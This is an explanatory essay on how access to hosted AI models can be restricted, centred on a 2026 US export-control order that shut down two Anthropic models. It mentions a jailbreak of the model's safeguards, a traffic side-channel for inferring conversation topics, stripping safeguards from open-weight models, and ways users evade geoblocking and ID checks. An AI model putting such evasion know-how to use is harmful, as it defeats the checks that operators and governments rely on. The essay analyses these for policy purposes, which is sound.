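# Why governments need AI developers' help to restrict access to models

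## What does it take to restrict access to an AI model?

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they or a cloud company run, and customers use these "hosted" models over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

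A government may want a targeted restriction, which keeps a model from some users, places, organisations or uses while leaving it open to everyone else. The United States attempted one in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company shut off both for every customer. Whether anyone can restrict access more narrowly depends on the checks between a user and the model. When a company hosts the model, it runs nearly all of those checks.

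### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer in Lyon writes a tool that sends questions to Claude through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a hosted model. Anthropic's public documentation gives enough detail to trace a question from the tool to the answer.

According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the programmer first needs an account and then, usually, an API key. The company can turn an applicant away at this step. It offers the service only in supported countries and regions, and it limits how much each customer organisation may spend in a month and how many requests it may send in a minute. How much the company knows about the person behind the account depends on what it asked at sign-up, and a government sees none of this step.

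An API key is a secret string of characters sent with every request, which lets the company identify, up to a point, who sent it. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Authentication*, a personal key acts as one user and stops working when that user leaves the organisation. A service account key belongs to a piece of software, such as a customer's website. An older type, the workspace key, isn't tied to any user and keeps working after the employee who created it has left. If five colleagues share a personal key, the company can't tell them apart by the key. The company can reject a key outright, or accept it but refuse access to the particular resource requested; Anthropic's *HTTP errors* lists a separate code for each refusal. The company therefore already has the basic machinery for withholding one model from one customer. A government watching the network cannot read the key, because it is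 encrypted in transit.

Each request also arrives from an IP address, the number the company's servers use to send the reply back. The company can use this address to estimate which country the request came from and refuse service on that basis, which is called geoblocking. Customers can also restrict a key to a list of approved addresses, so that a thief cannot use it from any other address.

The user's connection to the model is the only step that a government can observe and block for itself, provided it controls the network in between. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues) reports that an internet provider under government orders sees the IP addresses at both ends and usually the site's domain name, which the user's software sends unencrypted when it opens the connection. The provider does not see the encrypted contents, which include the name of the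 model. Anthropic serves all its models from the same domain, so blocking that domain blocks the weakest Claude model along with the strongest. The domain name is also becoming harder to read, because *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard that encrypts it. When an earlier version of the technique appeared, China blocked every connection that used it, including innocuous ones, according to Hall and colleagues.

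Encrypted traffic still reveals a little about a conversation, because a hosted model sends its answer in pieces whose size and timing form a pattern. For *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded the encrypted traffic of 28 models answering questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained software to tell the two apart. They projected that if one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, the software could pick out between 5 and 20 per cent of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models. The test covered only one topic, in 100 phrasings, and some providers have since added countermeasures. The pattern also builds up only as the answer streams back, so the method is better suited to monitoring people than to blocking requests.

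Inside the company's system, the question is checked by a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags as risky. The categories in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* include requests that could enable cyberattacks or biological harm, or help build a competing model. The classifier can block a request before the model starts answering or stop an answer partway through. The system then returns a refusal or, if the tool allows it, falls back to a less capable model by passing it the same question. Only the operator can see or block anything at this point, because only it has the decrypted text.

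If the question passes, the model answers it. Training has already taught the model to decline some dangerous requests, but much of the difference between products lies outside the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, and Fable has additional safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public and Mythos to a small group of partners. The answer goes back with identifiers for the request and the customer organisation, so the company can trace it later.

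The last part is the log of questions and answers, which can't stop the requests it records but can help the company identify accounts to close. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for keeping API questions and answers, with exceptions for complying with the law and enforcing the usage policy. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic does not store their questions and answers unless it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse, though it still keeps the classifiers' results. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option from most customers for its most capable models, on the ground that some attacks can only be detected across many requests. For example, a user might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through.

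Governments have to ask for the log. For US agencies, OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* requires a subpoena, court order or warrant for account details, and a warrant or its equivalent for the text of conversations, with an exception for emergencies that threaten life. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for account details and 146 for content in the first half of 2026, up from 224 and 75 in the previous six months, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. The policy also requires each request to identify the account and the period, so the procedure suits an investigator who already has a suspect but is of little use to a government that wants to know which of a service's users are foreign.

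Customers can also buy access to Claude through cloud companies. On some of these services, including Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company operates the system, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud company as the party that processes the data. Restricting access to a model sold this way requires both companies to cooperate, and one company's logs will be incomplete.

### When the weights are public

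None of these steps is possible once a user has downloaded an open-weight model. The model runs on the user's own computer, so there is no account to close or key to revoke. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model, but a developer loses all of these abilities for each copy it releases. A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such tools trivial for users to disable, and counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to remove safeguards.

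Once a model's weights are public, no one can roll back the copies already in circulation or make users install a fix, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but military users allegedly adopted them anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes these allegations as evidence that a licence offers little practical security once the weights are public. Developers can also embed a watermark in a model's output, or a fingerprint in the model that lets them trace modified versions to their source. Both are harder to sustain than on a hosted service, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and neither prevents anyone from using the model.

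The main decision about access therefore comes before a model is released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places models on a spectrum from internal use only, through hosted services, to full publication. There are also intermediate options. *Beyond the Binary* suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the most capable models, which controls who gets the first copy but not what they do with it. Still, people have good reasons to want open weights, including privacy, independent research and freedom from a handful of suppliers.

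Open models limit what restricting a hosted model can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Users who are denied access to a hosted model can download and run an open one instead, so the restriction withholds roughly the capabilities that open models still lack.

### What a restriction can target

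Restrictions on hosted models differ in what the operator has to find out. A restriction on persons depends on a fact about the person using the model, such as nationality or age. The June order was of this kind, and nothing in the path above records nationality. A restriction on places depends on where the user is, which the operator can roughly determine from the IP address.

To restrict access by organisation, an operator must know who its customer is and perhaps who owns it. Operators often enforce such restrictions with an allow-list, approving certain users or organisations and refusing everyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos for defensive security work, is an example, and OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the companies for setting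 the terms of such schemes ad hoc. Governments can use lists too. On 26 June the US Commerce Secretary allowed a set of named organisations back onto Mythos 5. The letter granting this access, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also covered "their foreign national employees", so access now depended on belonging to an approved organisation rather than on nationality.

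A restriction on uses or capabilities ignores who is asking and looks at the request. That is the classifier's job.

US export controls, the body of law behind the June order, make similar distinctions. They require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them for civilian items that also have military uses. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user, according to BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024).

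An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a firm in Boston shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on its staff, US law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* page, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people such as refugees; everyone else is a foreign person. If someone has two foreign nationalities, the Bureau generally counts the one acquired last.

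BIS normally publishes its rules, but it can also privately send a single company an "is-informed" letter saying that the company now needs a licence for a given export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new rule would need, and a company that ignores it faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the June order was most likely such a letter, though it is far from clear that using a hosted model counts as an export.

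### Two errors

Any restriction can fail by blocking someone who is permitted or by letting in someone who is not. A precise restriction keeps both errors low. Eliminating only one is easy, because an operator can let everyone in to avoid the first error or shut the model down for everyone to avoid the second.

Even a small error rate can hurt many people when few users are barred. Suppose a service has a million users, 1,000 of whom are barred from a certain model, and its check is right 99 per cent of the time for both groups. The check would block 990 of the barred users and 9,990 of the permitted ones, so about ten in every eleven people it blocked would be permitted users.

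Operators can catch more prohibited use if they accept blocking more legitimate use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the company's cybersecurity classifiers, which block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It makes the same trade in biology, accepting that some legitimate researchers will be sent to a less capable model because it judges that misuse could be catastrophic. A company can defend this trade for weapons-related science, but it may be harder to defend for a rule about nationality, where a wrong guess locks a citizen out of a tool they work with every day.

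### What a developer can contribute

Developers can help a government limit both errors by operating controls they already have, building new ones, and sharing what they know about users and risks. These kinds of help require very different amounts of effort and goodwill.

A company can quickly restrict access using controls it already has, such as suspending a key, dropping a country from its supported list or adding a name to an allow-list. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and both models were offline within hours.

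Building a control takes skilled people and time. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also interrupts more ordinary coding work than before. Before the launch, the company had already doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. An official can demand such a classifier but would struggle to specify how it should work, let alone build it. Reddie grants that private firms may have technical expertise that governments lack, but adds that their commercial incentives do not always match public aims.

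Information is the least visible of the three and possibly the hardest to replace. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and give official testers early access to new models. Legal process does not produce the same information, because a warrant for a named account returns only that account's records. It will not reveal an espionage campaign that is spread over many accounts and that nobody outside the company has noticed.

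## Why did an order about foreign users shut two models for everyone?

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order on Friday 12 June 2026. It took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties. Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night. This explanation is convincing for the first evening, but less so for the two and a half weeks that followed, and for Mythos 5, which only a small group of known partners could use.

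### From release to shutdown

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that in early March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". After that, defence contractors could no longer use its models on government contracts.

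Mythos caused a second quarrel. In April Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to 12 Project Glasswing partners, and later to about 40 more US software companies. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration then approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials reportedly suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked it to. This targeted restriction seems to have gone smoothly because the government named a single organisation and Anthropic knew which organisations had access.

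Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, stressing that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

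The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that on a 1 pm call, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

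Axios reported the next day that officials set the 90-minute deadline in the phone call, some four hours before the letter. Herrera and Nolan also put it before the export controls. Later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, tend to treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the controls. The order matters because at 1 pm officials wanted the models withdrawn from everybody. They first distinguished between foreigners and Americans in the letter, which gave no time to prepare.

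### The wording of the letter

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and its report ran in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", which was not strictly a ban on foreign use. The requirement applied until further notice, and he warned of criminal and civil penalties.

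That wording contains two tests, one of place and one of legal status. If using the model counts as an export, an American on holiday in Lisbon fails the first, because the service reaches her abroad. A British engineer in Boston on a work visa fails the second. An Indian citizen who lives in Ohio as a lawful permanent resident passes both, since permanent residents are exempt, but a passport check alone would have turned him away. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal definition of a foreign person also includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic publicly described the order as covering "any foreign national", which is simpler but not quite the same group.

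Lutnick's legal ground for the order was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use or obtain the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy. Lutnick gave few supporting facts and did not explain what those users might do with the models. He also did not limit the order to those countries, and that mismatch matters to the separate question of whether it was lawful.

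The order's breadth was also new. The Commerce Department has regularly sent private letters of this kind to American chip companies, requiring licences for sales to particular parties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A chip maker that receives one can look up the named customer and stop the shipment. The letter to Anthropic described a class of people that includes most of the world's population instead of naming customers, so the company had to work out which of its users belonged to that class.

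The order also applied inside Anthropic, where many foreign-born staff needed the models for their work. Staff were probably the only users the company could have sorted by immigration status that evening, since an employer generally has that information. But Rozenshtein points out that controls reaching foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

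### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case on Saturday. *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces it. Sacks reasoned that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who should never have Mythos's hacking abilities get them. A partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown such a failure. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks, he refused. Sacks also questioned how Anthropic could call a breach of the safeguards minor after promoting the idea of Mythos as a cyberweapon.

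Other officials gave further reasons. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists reported worries about unauthorised Chinese access. An official also told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

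Anthropic answered that the finding was narrow. On the night of the shutdown, it said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic reports that every model it tested could do the same, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, foreign users who lost access to Fable could get the same help from Kimi that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable.

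Many security specialists sided with the company. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Its more than 100 signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Defense One (2026) reported that they also argued that programmers and security teams need such tools to fix flaws in new and old code before adversaries find them, and that Fable's protections were so aggressive that specialists were joking about them on launch day.

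Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's report, so her opinion is more useful than most. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. However, Anthropic alone had chosen to show her the report.

The open letter's phrase "not uniquely good" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. Anthropic's defence of Fable depends on a narrower claim, that the bypass never gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, which could be true even if the signatories are wrong.

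Much of the dispute arose because officials looked at what would become available if the safeguards failed completely, while Anthropic looked at what had actually got through. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what got through, but the officials' worry had some basis. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of blocked abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak before the launch and reported progress towards a universal one, according to thezvi, who cites Anthropic's documentation for Fable.

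The two sides also disagreed about what the government had asked for. Sacks presented the request as fixing one known bypass, which is a limited job. But according to press accounts summarised by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could get past, which many AI security experts consider impossible with present methods. A company might accept the first demand within hours but be unable to honestly accept the second. Anthropic's later classifier shows that the limited fix was possible, though not in 90 minutes.

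They also disagree on whether the government had cleared the release. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable and approved its deployment. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic gave notice several times and nobody objected. Officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that a jailbreak was possible, since it does not believe any developer can rule them out.

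In July a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, what the order was based on. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, according to S&P Global (2026), but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked who did the evaluation, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, but it is hard to reconcile with an emergency, and the government never publicly disclosed a specific threat that might explain one.

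### The way back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, and an Anthropic executive in Seoul told reporters he was very confident the models would be back "in the coming days".

The models did not come back on 18 June, despite claims that they returned that day with nationality checks. That evening, Herrera and Nolan still called it a mystery how access would return. Lutnick's next letter, dated 26 June, left the restrictions on Fable in place. Anthropic says Fable returned on 1 July for users globally, and does not mention a nationality check.

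The 26 June letter restored access to Mythos 5 only. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as the listed organisations and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie describes the organisations as major US firms and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for these trusted partners, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The licence requirement still applied to organisations not on the list.

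Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether after Anthropic promised to cooperate more closely on security. Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services and was due to return later on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable had been unavailable for 19. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners at home and abroad.

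The government ended up with a model behind a stricter filter for the public and a stronger version for a list of organisations. Neither arrangement requires Anthropic to know an individual user's nationality. Neither the company nor the government ever applied the rule that caused the shutdown selectively to the public.

### Could Anthropic have cut off fewer people?

On the night itself, Anthropic wrote only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". In its post of 30 June, it explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Lawyers and reporters have mostly repeated this explanation, which is not independent evidence that it is true. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), for instance, reports Anthropic's announcement that blocking only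 foreign persons was not technically feasible on short notice.

The parts of Anthropic's systems that outsiders can see support this explanation. An account, an API key and an IP address do not reveal a user's citizenship, which is even harder to determine when the customer is a business. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, employs developers who work remotely from Canada. Anthropic could have known Legion well as a business and still not known whether a given request came from an American in the office or a Canadian in Toronto.

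Hardly anyone accused Anthropic outright of cutting off more people than it had to. Sacks complained instead that it had kept Fable running for too long. Reddie remarks in passing that the full shutdown "may also serve a political purpose", presumably because it made American customers feel the order's effects. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* notes that Anthropic shut off everyone "rather than carving out a subset of users", but does not say how it should have done so.

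Anthropic already restricted its service by country, so it could probably have quickly limited Fable to people connecting from inside the United States. Most Americans would have kept access, but so would visa holders, foreign students and other foreign persons in the country. That would not have met the terms of the letter, because Lutnick had explicitly included deemed exports, the category that covers those users. To run a US-only service lawfully, Anthropic would have needed him to agree to overlook them, at least temporarily. Anthropic does not mention asking for this in either of its public accounts.

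The most direct challenge came from a Hacker News commenter, antirez, who asked why Anthropic couldn't request passports and give Fable to the people who supplied them. Another user replied that such a system takes a lot of time and money to build. A third argued that even a few mistakes in a nationality check could expose the company to serious criminal charges. This last point seems to me*—*

and the penalties in the letter bear it out*—*the strongest of the three. Lutnick threatened punishment for admitting a foreigner without a licence and none for locking out an American. Faced with those terms, a cautious company will accept any number of wrongly blocked citizens to avoid one unlicensed foreign user.

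The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argues that the order would have done far less damage if Anthropic had collected its users' nationality, and that the company's preference for gathering little personal data left it with no "surgical option". This is true, but collecting nationality from an enormous public user base would have been a lot to ask before any government had ordered an AI company to use it. Many Americans would also have disliked it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, whom thezvi quotes, said that the prospect of verifying everyone who used the model "raises huge flags".

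A few days' notice would have made more difference to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5. Anthropic had a small number of Mythos partners and knew who they were. It could have asked each American partner to limit access to staff who were citizens or permanent residents, whom employers can generally identify. Some partners would have needed time to separate their staff, and others might have declined, but this looks like it would have taken days rather than months. For Fable, a few days would hardly have been enough to design an identity check, let alone verify the general public. The open letter's signatories asked for enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", and the Atlantic Council wants the government to publish a notice period for future orders.

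Anthropic's explanation, that the order took effect immediately, is weakest for the later part of the outage. It can explain why the company had no check ready on the first night, but not why it still offered no verified service on the fifteenth day. Most likely, a check did not seem worth building. Both sides kept predicting a quick settlement, and Anthropic was already working on the classifier that might end the controls. Officials had also wanted the models offline for everyone before they wrote anything about foreigners, so a service for verified Americans might not have satisfied them.

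Legion, which sued the government on 23 June, blames the order alone. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion's complaint argues that Anthropic "took no independent action" against Legion and only obeyed the order under threat of enforcement. Legion has an obvious interest in making that argument. Its Canadian developers would have lost Fable even if the restriction had affected only foreign users, so its case provides little evidence about whether Anthropic went too far.

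The 26 June letter is better evidence because it shows what a workable order looked like. If Lutnick had listed approved organisations on 12 June, those organisations might have kept access to Mythos 5 without interruption. Fable 5 had no such list of users, and keeping it available only to Americans would have required checking each person.

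## How can a provider tell who is using a model?

Nationality is a legal status that a provider can't determine from a request alone. To apply a rule like the June order, the provider has to link each request to an account, the account to a person, and the person to a citizenship or immigration status. Providers' existing data help with the first link and a little with the second. The third normally requires a document showing the person's status, or confirmation from an employer who has already seen one.

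### Location

Geoblocking is the easiest check. Users don't have to submit anything, and a company that already geoblocks can add or remove a country within hours.

The provider sees the IP address of the machine that connects to it directly, which may be far from the user. If the programmer in Lyon runs the tool on a rented server in Virginia, Anthropic receives requests from Virginia. Some companies send all their staff's internet traffic through one office, so an employee in Toronto can appear to be in New York. Anyone can get the same effect with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that relays traffic through a server elsewhere.

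Knowing exactly where a user is, or where they live, does not establish their nationality. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who paid for Claude and used it for work. When Anthropic asked for identification, the subscriber sent a Russian passport and immediately lost the account. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand, and its published rules do not bar Russian citizens. Holders of Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences, but nobody has confirmed that nationality was the cause. A provider that wanted to exclude Russia would have to decide whether to exclude people in Russia or people with Russian passports, and only the second rule would exclude this subscriber.

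Geoblocking also lets some users through when a restriction is based on location. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), a study of ChatGPT in scientific research, found more use in countries where the service was prohibited than elsewhere. Scientists there may have had a greater need for it, and they might have used it even more without the block, so the comparison doesn't show how many people the block stopped. But that much use would be unlikely if the block had stopped nearly everyone. In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps against users in unsupported countries because it kept detecting API traffic from China.

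Anthropic goes further than OpenAI by banning accounts it suspects are controlled by people in China. But WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reported that the company's safeguards "have often failed", and that Chinese social media filled with users' impressions of Fable 5 after its release in June. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, hints that relayed Chinese traffic helps explain why Singapore led the world in Claude use per head in April 2026. Singapore might have ranked high anyway, because it is a rich, English-speaking business centre.

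Software on the user's own machine can give a provider better evidence of the user's location, but collecting it can reduce users' trust. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) reports that Anthropic added such a check to Claude Code, its programming tool. From April 2026, when a user connected through a relay, the tool checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the relay's address pointed to China or a Chinese AI lab. It sent Anthropic the result by slightly changing the punctuation and date format of text that accompanied the user's request. A Reddit user found the code, called it "a fundamental violation of user trust", and argued that a skilled attacker could easily get round it. An Anthropic employee said that it was an experiment against unauthorised resellers, that stronger protections had since replaced it, and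 that the next day's release would remove it.

### Payment cards and phone numbers

A card number shows which bank issued the card, and a phone number includes a country code. To open an account with Anthropic, a user needs a phone number, a card from outside China and a matching billing address, according to Qian. These checks show that the account was opened with a card and phone number from a supported country. They also make it more expensive to open accounts in bulk. Providers generally have this data already, so they can start screening quickly, and customers give up little extra privacy.

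Payment cards and phone numbers are nearly useless as evidence of nationality. A Brazilian student in Ohio may well have an American card and phone number within weeks of arriving, while an American who has retired to Portugal may no longer have either. A company card is even weaker evidence, since it shows only where the finance department banks. Requiring a local card also turns away honest customers who cannot get one.

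People also trade cards, numbers and ready-made accounts. Sellers offer Claude accounts on Chinese shopping sites and on Telegram. The sign-up data for these accounts may be genuine, but they describe the seller rather than the buyer.

### Identity documents

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes the procedure. The user presents a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not scans, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Someone verifying an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

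A successful check shows that someone who looked like the photograph was holding the document that day. Only some documents also establish nationality. A US passport proves citizenship, but an ordinary US driving licence does not, because states also issue them to foreign residents. The holder of a foreign passport may also be an American citizen or a permanent resident. Anthropic lets users choose among these documents, so its check cannot currently sort them into the two groups that the June order distinguished. To do that, Anthropic would have to require passports, naturalisation papers or permanent resident cards, and find another way to verify refugees. Many Americans have no passport, and some of those who do would not upload it to use a chatbot.

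Anthropic also changed its privacy policy that summer, and some people connected the change with the order. ConductAtlas, a website that archives such documents, shows the old and new texts side by side. Anthropic published the new policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and it took effect on 8 July. A new clause on "Verification Data" covers an image of the user's identity document and the information on it, "such as your ID number and date of birth". It also covers the user's photo or video, a template of their facial geometry, and the result of the check. The clause does not mention citizenship but could cover it, because the information on a passport includes nationality.

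Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reported speculation that Anthropic might use the ID checks to readmit users who could prove US citizenship. The dates make it less likely that Anthropic wrote the policy for that purpose. A citizens-only service would also have excluded permanent residents and refugees, whom the order allowed. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans, not the Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform, where a nationality rule is hardest to apply.

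These checks reduce users' privacy. According to Gizmodo, researchers found earlier in 2026 that Persona had been comparing people's biometric data with government watchlists, and the chat service Discord then dropped its plan to verify ages through the firm. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* draws attention to the facial templates. These also carry legal risk for Anthropic, because people in Illinois can sue a business that takes such a template without their written consent. Anthropic promises not to train models on verification data and not to share it beyond its fraud-prevention partners, except where valid legal process requires it. Because of that exception, a government that pushes a provider to check every user's identity documents can later demand the passports and facial data the provider collects.

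The check takes much longer to extend than a geoblock. At the end of October, more than six months after introducing it, Anthropic still required it only in certain circumstances. Anthropic may have limited it by choice rather than for lack of capacity, but checking everyone would mean handling far more failures and appeals. Honest users fail because of blurry photographs, expired documents or mistyped registration numbers. They can try again, but some will presumably give up.

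Dishonest users can get past identity checks in other ways. Qian reports that forged documents and synthetic faces have defeated remote checks on major platforms, and that brokers recruit real people in poorer countries to pass them. Recruitment is the hardest method for a provider to detect because the document is real and the face matches, but somebody else then uses the account. The recruited person may suffer later if the broker resells the same data to open fraudulent bank accounts. When a provider checks only some users, it can be simpler to avoid a check than to defeat one. Qian reports that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering a check.

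### What each mistake costs

Suppose a provider has 10 million US accounts, of which foreign persons hold 2 per cent, and a nationality check that is right 99 per cent of the time for both foreign persons and permitted users. These figures are invented. The check blocks 198,000 of the 200,000 foreign accounts. It also wrongly blocks 98,000 of the 9.8 million permitted users' accounts, so about one blocked account in three is a mistake.

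Suppose the government fines the provider $300,000 for every foreign account it lets in, and the provider loses $100 in revenue for every permitted user it blocks. The provider could tighten the check, for example by rejecting any document that is even slightly unclear. It would then miss only 200 foreign accounts but wrongly block 5 per cent of permitted users.

| Option | Foreign accounts let in | Permitted accounts blocked | Fines | Lost revenue | Total cost |
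|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 200,000 | 0 | $60 billion | $0 | $60 billion |
| 99 per cent check | 2,000 | 98,000 | $600 million | $9.8 million | $609.8 million |
| Stricter check | 200 | 490,000 | $60 million | $49 million | $109 million |
| Shut down for everyone | 0 | 9.8 million | $0 | $980 million | $980 million |

The stricter check is better for the provider financially, although it blocks five times as many permitted users as the ordinary one. It avoids 1,800 misses but wrongly blocks 392,000 more users, or about 218 for each miss avoided. The provider therefore saves money with the stricter check if the fine for each miss is more than 218 times the cost of losing a customer, which here means a fine above roughly $22,000. US export law allows civil penalties of more than $300,000 for a single violation, though regulators can impose less, and it is unsettled whether each account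 would count as a separate violation.

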